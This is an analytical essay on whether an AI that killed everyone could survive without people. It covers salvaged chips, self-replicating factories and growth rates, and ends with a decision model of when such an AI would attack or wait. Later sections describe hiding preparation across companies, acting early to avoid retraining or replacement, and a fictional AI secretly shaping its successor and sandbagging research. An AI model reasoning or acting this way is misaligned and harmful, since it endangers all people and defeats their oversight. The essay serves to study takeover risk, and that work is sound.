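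The commenter answered that the power grid would collapse within days, so the AI would have no electricity to build anything. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for that reason. Many home panels shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries, wires and the panel's own electronics, and that his AI could too. The commenter had not realised that the AI was independent of the grid, and agreed that if it was, it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

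The agreement is narrower than it seems, because Byrnes chose an AI that needs very little hardware. A 400-watt solar panel produces perhaps 60 to 80 watts when averaged over nights and cloudy days, so a single 700-watt processor running constantly would need batteries and about ten panels, which would fit on a large roof. Ten thousand processors would need about 100,000 panels, so the AI would have to take over a solar farm.

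The commenter also expected the first AI able to transform the world to need much more computing power than Byrnes expects. The introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) explains that Byrnes expects today's large language models to plateau and has a different kind of AI in mind. He supposes that this brain-like AI might need no more than one chip to match a person. If it needs a whole rack of processors instead, the AI in his example could not run on its one chip, and each new copy would need another rack.

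Before anyone noticed the misunderstanding about the grid, the commenter had guessed that AIs that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. Easily reached resources would be scarcer, and the AIs would have far less computing power than modern civilisation does. The commenter also thought automating the economy, rather than killing everyone, was the hard part of a takeover. This is close to the original argument's first premise, so someone can accept that premise and still think an AI would eventually recover.

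### A planet full of spare processors

A separate forum discussion began with the claim, which AI Impacts also makes, that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. To survive, the AI would first need at least a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as able as people.

A critic replied that the AI would need only one working site to start from. It could store energy in advance, or already occupy a data centre with its own power station. It might also take control of the computers embedded in ordinary equipment, and use them to keep part of the grid running for a while and shut the rest down in an orderly way. Every new solar farm and automated factory would make this easier, so the claim that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI becomes weaker each year.

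The first writer accepted that the electricity might last for months but doubted that the AI could replace its chips. Even with 10,000 robots, the writer thought, it would be hard for the AI to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. The critic answered that the AI could take centuries to make them, because it would inherit a planet full of GPUs. The critic understood the working half-life of semiconductors to be several decades, especially for unused chips, and expected billions of processors to work a century later, some after minor repairs. These would include millions of new processors in warehouses or on their way to customers.

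The billions presumably include ordinary processors in laptops and phones, most of which would be poor substitutes for AI chips. The forecast also depends heavily on the chips' half-life. After a century, about one chip in ten would still work if the half-life were 30 years, but only one in a thousand if it were ten. The critic gave no measurements for chips in storage, and records from working data centres mostly cover less than a decade.

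A third participant suggested that better software could make up for missing chips. By the time an AI could kill everyone, it might be improving its own software so fast that it could become able to rebuild within weeks or months. Another participant objected that "some robots" would not be enough. Unless the AI could make its hardware another way, it would need enough robots to run chip factories and supply those factories with materials such as silicon and ultra-pure water. If the argument depended on an easy way to build tiny self-copying machines, this participant wanted its defenders to admit that.

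### Robots that build robots

The AI's robots might wear out before its chips do. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots, but that to keep running afterwards it would need machines that worked without people. One commenter thought a single robot might be enough, given a roomful of equipment and a roof covered in solar panels. Another replied that the robot and the panels would wear out long before the robot could make new chips or panels.

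They then agreed that the first task would be to build a second robot, since any accident to a lone robot could end the effort. Suppose that a robot builds two others on average before it breaks down for good, and that builds and breakdowns happen at random. A line that starts with one robot then has a 1 in 2 chance of dying out. With ten robots at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. One commenter pointed out that an AI might find 1,000 robots in a single factory. Starting with that many would be much safer than starting with one.

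Another worry was that each robot built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise than the one that built it. If the original robot builds two copies in its lifetime, but each generation builds only 80% as many per robot as the one before, later generations number about 2, 3.2, 4.1, 4.2 and 3.4, and keep shrinking until none are left.

Copies need not get worse, though. Engineers have long made accurate tools with less accurate ones. For example, a machinist can make three flat metal plates without a flat one to copy, by scraping them until every pair matches. Scrap-built robots would improve or deteriorate depending on whether the AI could measure and correct their faults.

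Lee said that an AI needing only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, because it could constantly repair or replace them. That helps at the start, when most of the work is collecting and fixing things, but it would help less later, when the robots had to work at mines and factories far from the nearest repair shop. Lee also pointed out that nobody knows how to manufacture a hand that heals from a cut as a human hand does.

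### Decay against rebuilding

Salvage gives the AI time rather than a permanent living. The earlier formula for how long a site's spare processors last is easier to use here with a half-life, *h*, the time in which half of the remaining chips fail. An AI that starts with *N*<sub>0</sub> chips and needs *K* of them has this long before it must start making new ones:

*T* = *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*N*<sub>0</sub>/*K*)

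If a stock of ten million has to stay above ten thousand, it can shrink by a factor of 1,000, which takes almost exactly ten half-lives. With a half-life of ten years, the AI would have about a century to restart manufacture. These numbers are illustrative.

| Half-life of chips | Share failing each year | Time for 10 million to fall to 10,000 | Time for 100 million to fall to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
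| 2 years | 29% | 20 years | 27 years |
| 7 years | 9% | 70 years | 93 years |
| 10 years | 7% | 100 years | 133 years |
| 17 years | 4% | 169 years | 226 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 299 years | 399 years |

The failure rates estimated earlier for working GPUs, mostly 4 to 9% a year, correspond to half-lives of about 17 and 7 years.

Making the chips last longer extends the time available more than finding more of them. Ten times as many chips add only a third to that time, whereas doubling their half-life doubles it. Better software has the same effect as more chips, since an AI that learned to do the same work on half as many chips would gain one half-life.

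If chips failed only while running, a supply of ten million, used ten thousand at a time, would last more than 14,000 years. That figure is unrealistic because chips also deteriorate in storage, but it suggests that shelf life, rather than wear, might determine how long the supply lasts.

Estimates of how long rebuilding would take vary widely. The forum post suggests that building a large robotic infrastructure would take about a year, but this assumes an AI that has secretly taken over a country with its people and industry intact. Lee guessed that people would need decades to restart the chip industry without its workers. If an AI with ten million chips needed 50 years to rebuild, a chip half-life of five years would be enough. The commenter's 300 years would require a half-life of 30 years, and 3,000 years would require one of 300.

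The calculation so far assumes that the AI's need for chips stays constant, but a growing workforce of robots would need more of them. Suppose each robot needs one chip, the AI starts with 1,000 robots, and the number of chips halves every ten years. If the number of robots doubled every two years, they would run out of unused chips after about 22 years, when there would be 2.2 million robots and 2.2 million chips. If the number of robots doubled only every ten years, this would happen after 66 years, with 100,000 of each. An AI that needed a million robots to restart the chip industry would reach that number only with the faster growth, so rapid growth might be the better plan even though it would cause the shortage sooner.

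The number of chips per robot could matter more than either rate. One commenter on the forum post said some people seem to believe that running each robot in real time will always take at least 10,000 high-quality GPUs. Ten million chips would then run only 1,000 robots, so the workforce would start shrinking immediately and could never grow. Another commenter thought the chips in a self-driving car would be roughly enough to control one robot. Byrnes's scenario is plausible if that second estimate is right, but it has almost no chance of working if each robot needs 10,000 GPUs.

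### What would break the model

Assuming a fixed half-life is convenient but probably wrong over a century. As chips age, those of the same design might fail at about the same time. A leaking warehouse roof would expose everything beneath it to damp, and salt air would corrode equipment faster near the coast than inland. With only a few robots, the AI could protect only a small part of what it had inherited, so many of its ten million chips might be useless before it reached them.

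The other parts would fail at different times. A car battery lasts a few years in use and soon deteriorates if left flat. Rubber seals harden, lubricants break down, and the capacitors in power supplies dry out. The AI would also have to keep copying its software and technical library, because disks fail and flash memory slowly loses its contents. It could probably learn to make simple batteries and lubricants well before it could make chips, but it would need to do so within years rather than a century.

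Restarting a chip factory requires materials that nobody can store for decades, such as the light-sensitive coatings that help print patterns on silicon, which typically expire within about a year. The AI would have to make new ones, which means restarting part of the chemical industry first. Metals would be less of a problem than the commenter suggests, since scrapyards and abandoned buildings contain metal that people have already mined and refined. But the AI couldn't salvage the fuel that people have already burned.

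Survivors could also stop the AI before it finished rebuilding. They would want the same batteries, tools and solar panels, and the AI would find it hard to hide a solar farm. The forum post points out that, unlike people, an AI needs a constant supply of electricity. Robots guarding panels or pursuing survivors would not be building more robots. This problem doesn't arise in Byrnes's example, where everyone is already dead.

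### A simpler chip industry

Salvaging what people left behind would let an AI postpone much of the work of rebuilding industry, but it would eventually need new chips. Most descriptions of the task assume that the AI would have to restore today's industry. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI would have to bring together everything from silicon mining and chipmaking to metal casting and final assembly, and that the logistics alone would take a long time. That argument is about an AI preparing to do without people while they are still alive.

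Byrnes thinks a minimal industry could be far simpler than the existing one, because people have designed theirs to make chips cheaply rather than simply. His example is printing the pattern on a chip. Today's most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints a large area at once but requires some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern one spot at a time. Byrnes says it can draw finer details and is vastly easier to build, but is so slow that people would never use it for mass production. An AI that did not have to compete on cost could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines.

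A rough calculation shows how slow this would be. The time needed to draw one layer is the electric charge that the coating requires divided by the current of the beam. Take a coating that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a chip of 8 square centimetres with half its area to be drawn, and a beam of one nanoampere:

*t* = (10<sup>−4</sup> × 4) / 10<sup>−9</sup> = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

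A chip with 50 such layers would occupy the machine for about 230 days, so a million machines would make about 1.6 million chips a year. Byrnes's figure of millions of machines is therefore about right for an AI expanding quickly.

An AI that only wanted to avoid running out of chips would need far fewer machines. A population of 10,000 chips with a half-life of ten years loses about 670 a year, and about 420 machines, which would fit in a few large buildings, could replace them. Breakdowns and failed chips would raise the number of machines needed, while faster beams or more sensitive coatings would lower it. The estimate still makes the claim about printing look reasonable, at least for slow replacement.

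Besides printing the chip, the AI would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch thin layers, add tiny amounts of other elements in the right places and wire the finished chip to other components. Electron-beam machines also need a high vacuum, stable power and very precise moving parts, and one that takes 230 days to draw a single chip must stay accurate the whole time.

Older chip designs would be easier to make. In 2018 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage, using ready-made silicon and second-hand equipment. A salvaging AI might have both, but an advanced AI processor has tens of billions of transistors. An AI could use simple chips to control motors and pumps and save its advanced processors for thinking. That would slow the loss of those processors but would not replace any.

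Byrnes is probably right that cost has made the chip industry more complicated than it needs to be. Nobody has shown how much simpler it could become and still produce chips able to run an advanced AI. No factory has worked the way he proposes, so the AI would have no complete manual and would have to design and test much of the industry itself. He also points out that computing devices can be grown from ordinary materials such as plants and oxygen, as brains are. Growing them would avoid the need for chip factories but would take even more invention.

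Solar panels look easier. A commenter in the single-robot discussion noted that there are many kinds, including some that use dyes or polymers instead of silicon, and suspected that at least one would be fairly straightforward to make. Existing panels would also keep producing some electricity after their usual life of 25 to 30 years.

### An inheritance that only some systems could use

Salvage is a good reply to the claim that any AI that killed everyone before automating the economy would soon stop working. An AI like the one Byrnes describes might survive killing everyone, although AI Impacts points out that an AI would be taking a risk if it did so without first securing its whole supply chain.

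The reply depends on the abilities that Byrnes gives his AI. It can recognise a useful part in a wrecked car, work out why an inverter has shut down and repair a robot when no spare parts exist. Later it has to decide which industries to rebuild and in what order. It also has working robots on the first day. An equally clever AI without robots could not collect the chips, even though it would know where they were.

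A narrow system skilled only at one kind of attack could not make use of the same warehouses. Even if it had two robots, it could not direct them to wire a battery to a solar panel. It would stop running when its site lost power or an essential part failed.

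## Why indefinite growth may need invention

Suppose an AI has outlived everyone and runs a complete industry, either because it rebuilt one from salvage or because machines were already doing all the work when people died. It can make every part it needs using methods people developed. According to the second premise of the original argument, it still wouldn't be self-sufficient unless it could innovate without end. That is not obvious, because a machine can copy itself without inventing anything.

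### A machine that follows a tape

John von Neumann, whose ability Byrnes gave to his imaginary AI, wanted to show how a self-reproducing machine could work. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his simplest design. The machine has an arm and a tape of instructions, and it moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part and throws it back if it isn't the one the tape calls for. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one and joins the two. When the new machine is complete, the original copies its tape into it and switches it on.

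A common objection was that such a machine would have to contain a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this by using the tape twice. The machine first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it without interpreting it, much as someone can photocopy a recipe in a language they can't read. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the machine builds its copy "without really understanding what it is doing".

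Von Neumann proved that self-copying is possible for a second, more abstract design, a pattern on a grid. Each square of the grid is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. The pattern can carry out any computation and build any machine that its kinds of parts allow, including a copy of itself. With a different tape, it would build a different machine, but somebody has to write the new tape, and that would take invention. Von Neumann hardly addressed whether a line of such machines could improve over the generations.

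### What the surroundings supply

A robot can copy itself easily if its surroundings supply most of the copy. In an extreme case, it only has to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, which is far less work than starting with rock.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would mine the soil for raw material and build more factories using established methods. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much.

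The team devoted much of its work to *closure*, or whether a factory can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Measured as a percentage, closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-copying system can make.

For example, a 100-tonne factory with 96% closure can make 96 tonnes of each copy. The other 4 tonnes, perhaps chips and precision bearings, have to come from a stock that people supplied. If the stock holds 400 tonnes, the factory and its descendants can make 100 copies before growth stops. In general, a stock of mass *S* allows *S* / (*M*(1 − *c*)) copies of a factory with mass *M* and closure *c*.

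| Closure | Stock used by each copy | Copies from a 400-tonne stock | Doublings before growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 40 | 5.4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 100 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 400 | 8.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 4,000 | 12.0 |
| 100% | None | No limit from the stock | No limit from the stock |

Raising closure from 96% to 99.9% allows forty times as many copies, but if the number of factories doubled every year, growth would end only about five years later. The factories would then start to fail as the parts they couldn't make wore out. A system without full closure is therefore not self-sufficient, even if it never grows.

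Full closure can also be extremely slow. The NASA team considered a lunar factory that could extract all 84 elements commonly used in industry. It would take roughly 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of the elements are so rare that it would have to process vast amounts of soil. Engineers would do better to design a factory that needed fewer elements. That might take invention, but they could do the inventing before the factory left Earth.

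*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with a system that cannot make all its own parts and improving it until it can. As little as 12 tonnes of equipment would land on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely until it became autonomous. The smallest outcome would be 156 tonnes of industrial equipment and 60 humanoid robots. People on Earth could keep solving design problems while the industry grew, but an AI that had killed everyone would not have their help.

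Industry on Earth already has nearly full closure in materials, since it imports almost nothing from space except sunlight. The main thing it can't make for itself is its workforce. If machines could do all the work, industry as a whole could copy itself using the methods it already uses.

### Doubling every year without new ideas

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast such an industry could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do all the work people do but that technology otherwise stays the same. He uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each needs.

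His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), explains the calculation. If people consume nothing, everything an economy produces goes to one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. Von Neumann also worked out how to find the largest *g* such an economy can sustain.

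A simple case has only one industry, which makes machines out of machines. Suppose making 1 tonne of machines a year takes 1 tonne of existing machines, uses up 0.3 tonnes as material and wears out another 0.1. That leaves 0.6 tonnes for expansion. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

Binder's result for the real tables is similar. The figures below are for factories that run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

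| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The economy has to build robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become twice as costly | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month, and buildings 6, to become useful | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

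The last row would not apply if everyone were dead.

In an economy growing this fast, construction and machinery would make up about 37% of output, compared with about 6% now. Binder expects this shift to take several years, during which overall production would grow more slowly.

He concludes that an economy that can build its own workers needs no new ideas to grow. Consistent with this, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

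These estimates assume a great deal of earlier invention, because somebody must first create AI and robots that can do every essential job. One of Binder's replies to sceptics also depends on people being alive. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. If everyone were dead, there would be no human labour to draw on, and that one task could stop production, just as a lack of closure could.

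*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also considers much faster growth. Its estimate for full automation agrees with Binder's calculation, but it then uses the doubling times of living things as an upper limit on how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. One commenter thought this should be a lower limit instead, since nobody would assume that a robot can't outrun a cheetah. Either way, nobody knows how to build machines that copy themselves that fast, so those estimates do assume invention.

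Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about his work for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That is a fair criticism of his work as a forecast. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, although production of humanoids doubles every six months. But possibility is enough to judge the premise about invention, because growth does not always require innovation if an industry could double several times without a new idea.

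### When known methods run out

Binder's calculation is most reliable for the first few doublings. Building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the recoverable oil. Solar panels with batteries, or nuclear power, could replace it and give doubling times of about a year and a half. These figures use costs projected for 2030, so they assume a little progress.

Cotra considers growth over many orders of magnitude. Ten doublings would make an industry about 1,000 times larger, and thirty about a billion times larger. She expects AIs to start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, the AIs would need more chips, power and raw materials. They would then have to find new sources whenever the old ones became inadequate, adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters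 such as geomagnetic storms. She argues that all this would take new science and technology, eventually far beyond anything people have discovered.

Exponential growth strengthens her point about materials. A mineral that would last *R* years at today's rate of use will last log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *R* ln 2) years if its use doubles every year. A thousand-year supply would last about nine and a half years, and a million-year supply, though a thousand times as large, would last only about ten years longer.

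Heat would become a problem even sooner. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If an industry using that much energy doubled six times and ran on nuclear power, it would release nearly 1,300 terawatts of heat, or about 2.5 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar power would add less heat, because panels would mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

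However, an AI could solve many of these problems without inventing anything. Engineers already know how to protect a grid against geomagnetic storms. If copper became scarce, the AI could use aluminium in many of its cables, as people already do. Many published methods work but cost too much, and an AI could get through several shortages by trying them one after another. Cotra's argument becomes much stronger once those methods run out, or when something happens that nobody has written about.

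Binder also expects technology to change within a few doublings, but for a different reason. By then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and he expects whatever technology they created to transform production. His prediction assumes AIs that can invent, so it doesn't show how far an industry could grow if its AIs couldn't.

### Bostrom's low threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how little ability a system could start with and still grow almost without limit. He called this minimum the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold".

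*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, defines a *singleton* as internally coordinated and without opponents, and a *wise* one as patient and alert to existential risks. It counts a set of abilities as above the threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe.

Bostrom thinks the threshold is quite low. He argues that a united and patient humanity would already be above it, because it could postpone dangerous technologies and check each step before taking it. He even suggests that our species was above it 20,000 years ago, with nothing more advanced than stone axes, spear-throwers and fire. One member of the reading group objected that people then were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology. Another replied that those people had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never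 did.

Bostrom's examples of those above the threshold are all inventors, including the Stone Age people. People with stone axes could eventually reach other stars only because they and their descendants could invent everything needed to get there. A machine civilisation might therefore need very little inventiveness, but it would need some, because patience can make up for inventing slowly but not for being unable to invent.

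The reading group's guide adds that strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough, because an AI that was very good at AI research might give itself the skills it lacked. It would still need to be good at gaining new skills. Bostrom's threshold therefore requires little starting technology, but it doesn't support the idea that a system could grow forever without innovating.

### Bacteria

Bacteria are a better counterexample. They have lived on Earth for more than three billion years and have spread through its oceans, soil and deep rock without understanding anything. Each cell makes copies of itself from materials around it.

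In good conditions, some bacteria divide every 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in about two days if nothing ran out. But food runs out or waste builds up, and growth stops. A fixed design can multiply for as long as its surroundings suit it, which for bacteria is usually only hours.

They have also lived through changes that no fixed design could have survived. More than two billion years ago, some of them began filling the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of life at the time. This was pollution on a planetary scale, comparable to the industrial pollution Cotra expects AIs to face. Random genetic changes left some microbes better able to tolerate oxygen, and others came to depend on it, without any of them having to understand what was happening.

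Whether bacteria refute the premise depends on what counts as innovation. Bacteria don't have ideas, but their populations keep producing new designs, including defences against drugs that did not exist a century ago. This could count as open-ended under the formal definition from Hughes and colleagues, because it doesn't require a system to understand what it produces. So bacteria show that a population can survive indefinitely without intelligence, but not that it could do so without any source of new designs.

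AI systems that could not invent might conceivably rely on blind variation, as bacteria do, but this would work badly for anything as large as a factory. Suppose that one copying error in a billion is useful. A litre of bacteria can contain a trillion cells, and bacteria make roughly one error for every several hundred to a thousand copies of their genes, so each doubling of that population would produce about one to three useful errors. Even if every copy of a 100-tonne factory contained an error, it would take a billion copies to produce one useful error. Making that many would take about thirty doublings, and the copies would weigh 100 billion tonnes. Many of them would also be defective, because most changes to a complicated machine make it worse.

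An AI could try random changes in a simulation instead of building them, which would take far fewer resources. It would then be searching a defined space and could find only solutions that the simulation represented correctly. Cotra imagines that AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria. Such machines might be small and numerous enough to evolve usefully, but somebody would have to invent them first.

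### Persistence and two kinds of expansion

A population of AIs that outlived people could be self-sufficient in three different ways, which the premise treats as one. It could *persist* by replacing its machines as they wear out and staying roughly the same size. It could *expand within known conditions* by building more of the same machines wherever they already work. Or it could *expand into new conditions*, where its existing designs fail.

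| Achievement | Example | Invention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Replacing worn-out solar panels and recycling the old ones | None until a problem arises that known methods can't solve |
| Expansion within known conditions | Building copies of one solar farm across a desert | None until suitable places or materials run out |
| Expansion into new conditions | Moving industry to places where existing machines fail | Open-ended innovation, or blind variation on a huge scale |

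A population that cannot invent could still last a long time. Suppose that each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a problem that would destroy it and that no known method could solve. It would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000. The rate is made up, and it would probably be lower for a population spread over many sites, since one disaster would be less likely to destroy them all. But without a way to solve new kinds of problem, the population would eventually meet one that destroyed it.

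An industry expanding within known conditions can grow quickly for a short time or slowly for a long time. Growing twentyfold takes just over four years if it doubles every year, but about 300 years at 1% a year. Bacteria can't choose the slower rate, but an AI that could plan but not invent might choose it, or might stop growing before it ran out of materials. Cotra writes that if everyone died in 2036, AIs could probably "keep living, growing, and evolving for centuries". They might not need to invent anything to keep living and growing for that long, provided they grew slowly.

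Her formal definition is stricter, because it requires that the AIs be able to keep making copies until they approach hard physical limits. She expects that to involve colonising space, which would require solving problems that no industry on Earth has faced. On that reading, the premise is almost certainly true. She also allows readers who think space colonisation is impossible to take the Earth's carrying capacity for AI "life" as the limit instead. Reaching that limit would still take invention if it means as many AIs as the planet could support with the best possible technology. A population that invented nothing might reach it if it means as many as the planet could support with the designs people left behind, although that population could not count on staying there forever.

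## Whether dependence on people would deter an AI

An AI that still depended on people would have a reason not to kill everyone, even if it could. How reliable that restraint would be depends on what the AI wants and what it expects to happen if it waits.

### The murder-suicide argument

The case that AI Impacts makes for restraint has five steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive, so that it can go on pursuing them.
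2. It depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips.
3. It cannot be sure of replacing those people until it has practised their work.
4. People would notice it practising.
5. So an AI that kills everyone early puts its own future at risk, which makes the killing a potential murder-suicide and a poor route to lasting power.

In the fifth step, the AI's death is a risk rather than a certainty. AI Impacts grants that a powerful AI might work out how to run its whole supply chain, but thinks it would be "gambling its future on its own untested skills". If it was wrong about those skills, the engineers who could have corrected its mistakes would be dead.

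The fourth step relies on AI Impacts's view that it would be much harder to tell whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its goals than whether it was manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid. People might ask an AI to show that it could recreate itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes. AI Impacts calls this request obviously dangerous, because it would give the AI the practice it lacked.

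An AI could also try to enslave or persuade the people who already have the skills. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live all over the world and may disagree about politics and much else. Winning over a small group of the AI's choosing would be far easier.

*One does not simply replace the humans* reaches a similar conclusion from what people can offer an AI. People are unreliable, but they completely dominate the physical world and will work for money or a cause, and an advanced AI could supply either. The more useful the AI is, the more hardware they will build for it. Even an AI that wanted to do without people might therefore do best by working with them, perhaps on self-copying machines for the Moon or Mars that suited both sides.

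A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans* accepted that cooperation would be useful to an unfriendly AI but was not reassured, because the AI would ask itself at every step whether it was yet "self-sufficient enough to stop holding myself back". If so, years of good behaviour from an AI that needs people are very weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed them. Another commenter thought the argument meant people would have more time to act, but that they could still "spend a while disempowered before dying".

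### Partial solutions

A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for "more than zero days" and thought the interesting question was how many more. The commenter complained that the post was written without imagining being the AI and wanting to solve these problems, and so leaves out "obvious partial mitigations" and overstates the difficulties.

An AI that depends on people doesn't need all their skills before it attacks, only enough to keep going while it learns the rest. It could salvage existing hardware to postpone the need for new chips. It could also learn different jobs at different companies, so that no company would see the whole pattern.

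An AI might not even have to hide that it is learning to run a chip factory, because the factory's owner may be paying for its training. Step four assumes that people who notice will be alarmed. AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes AI systems that gain power largely because governments and companies want to use them. Its summary says that getting people to adopt the AI widely is not very difficult because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

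These partial solutions weaken steps three and four without removing the gamble. An AI that had run a factory for years with human engineers on call would still not know how it would manage if all factories, ports and power stations lost their workers on the same day. The closest thing to a full rehearsal would be a region where machines did everything for several years without outside help. People would be more likely to find such a region strange than they would a single automated factory.

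### Acting now or waiting

An AI with long-term goals would have to compare the gamble of acting now with the risks of waiting. Let

- *s* be its chance of lasting success if it acts now;
- *q* be its chance of lasting success if it first becomes self-sufficient and then acts;
- *d* be the chance that someone shuts it down, alters it or overtakes it before then.

If nothing short of lasting success is worth anything to the AI, acting now is better only if

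*s* > (1 − *d*)*q*

Suppose *s* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.9. If *d* is 0.3, waiting gives a chance of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, far better than 0.05. If *d* is 0.95, waiting gives only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and acting now is slightly better. The two options are equal when *d* is about 0.944, so the AI would prefer to act now only if it were almost sure of losing its chance by waiting.

In the table, *q* stays at 0.9 and *s* varies. The last two columns show the longest wait worth accepting if the AI's risk of being stopped or overtaken is the same each year.

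| Chance of success now (*s*) | Acting now is better if *d* is above | Longest wait at 10% risk a year | Longest wait at 50% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 43 years | 6.5 years |
| 5% | 94.4% | 27 years | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 77.8% | 14 years | 2.2 years |
| 45% | 50% | 6.6 years | 1 year |
| 80% | 11.1% | 1.1 years | 2 months |

An attack could have a high chance of killing everyone even if *s* is small, because to succeed the AI must kill everyone, or at least stop them from fighting back, and then rebuild without them. If it had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of rebuilding afterwards, *s* would be 0.05, but half of attempts would end in extinction. Dependence protects people by making an attack unattractive to the AI, so it gives them little protection if the AI attacks anyway.

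In the same example, if the AI's chance of rebuilding were 90%, *s* would be 0.45 and the AI would prefer to act whenever *d* was above 50%. So people who think an AI could easily live on what humanity left behind should expect dependence to be a much weaker deterrent.

Slow progress in robotics would give an AI more reason to act early, but would also make acting early more likely to be fatal to it. At a 10% risk a year, an AI that expected self-sufficiency in ten years would have a 31% chance of success by waiting. If it expected to wait fifty years, Lee's median forecast, that chance would be under 0.5%, and even a 5% chance now would look attractive. But a world fifty years from self-sufficiency would have few capable robots, which would make *s* much lower too.

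The AI could also reconsider every year, rather than choosing once between acting today and waiting for full self-sufficiency. If each year of waiting carried a 10% risk of losing the opportunity, another year would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than about a ninth, say from 5% to 5.6%. A rise from 80% to 85% would not justify the wait, because the 10% risk would reduce the 85% to about 77%. An AI reasoning this way might attack before it was self-sufficient, when its chance of success was high and no longer rising quickly.

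The formula also assumes that an AI gets nothing out of a world it doesn't control. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one participant argued that an AI might weigh the costs and benefits of a violent takeover and decide against it. Another replied that the framework already accounted for those costs, including the risk of failure, by requiring that a takeover be very easy and very likely to succeed. When the odds are close, even a small benefit from peaceful coexistence can make waiting the better choice. Suppose an AI that waited and never gained control still achieved a small fraction *c* of what it wanted, while one that attacked and failed achieved nothing. In the example where acting now was slightly better, any *c* above about 0.5% would make waiting better again.

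### Retraining, replacement and rivals

An AI's chance of surviving the wait depends partly on how often people change their models. About two months after assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was already assessing a successor. An AI that cared only about the goals of its own version might put *d* close to 1 over even a few years, which would give it a strong reason to act early or to make no long plans.

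Replacement would matter much less to an AI whose successor shared its goals. In AI 2027, a system called Agent-4 helps to design its successor, Agent-5, and secretly builds it to accumulate power and remove threats on Agent-4's behalf. Agent-4 also avoids doing good work on research that might expose it or get it replaced. Both tactics lower *d*, which makes patience more attractive. Preventing AIs from influencing their successors would therefore remove one route to a patient takeover, but it could give an AI that already had dangerous goals more reason to hurry.

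Other AIs could also end the wait. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked, and that the second might threaten the first even if people alone did not. That is a reason to stop people from building it, but not necessarily to kill them. An AI that had taken control could restrict their access to large computers and keep them working.

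Rival AIs would also make an early attack harder. They would depend on the same power stations and engineers, so killing everyone would damage their plans even if they didn't care about people. *One does not simply replace the humans* suggests that some of them would defend humanity. It also says that an AI aiming to kill everyone is no more likely to exist than one aiming to save everyone, and that people would give more hardware to helpful AIs.

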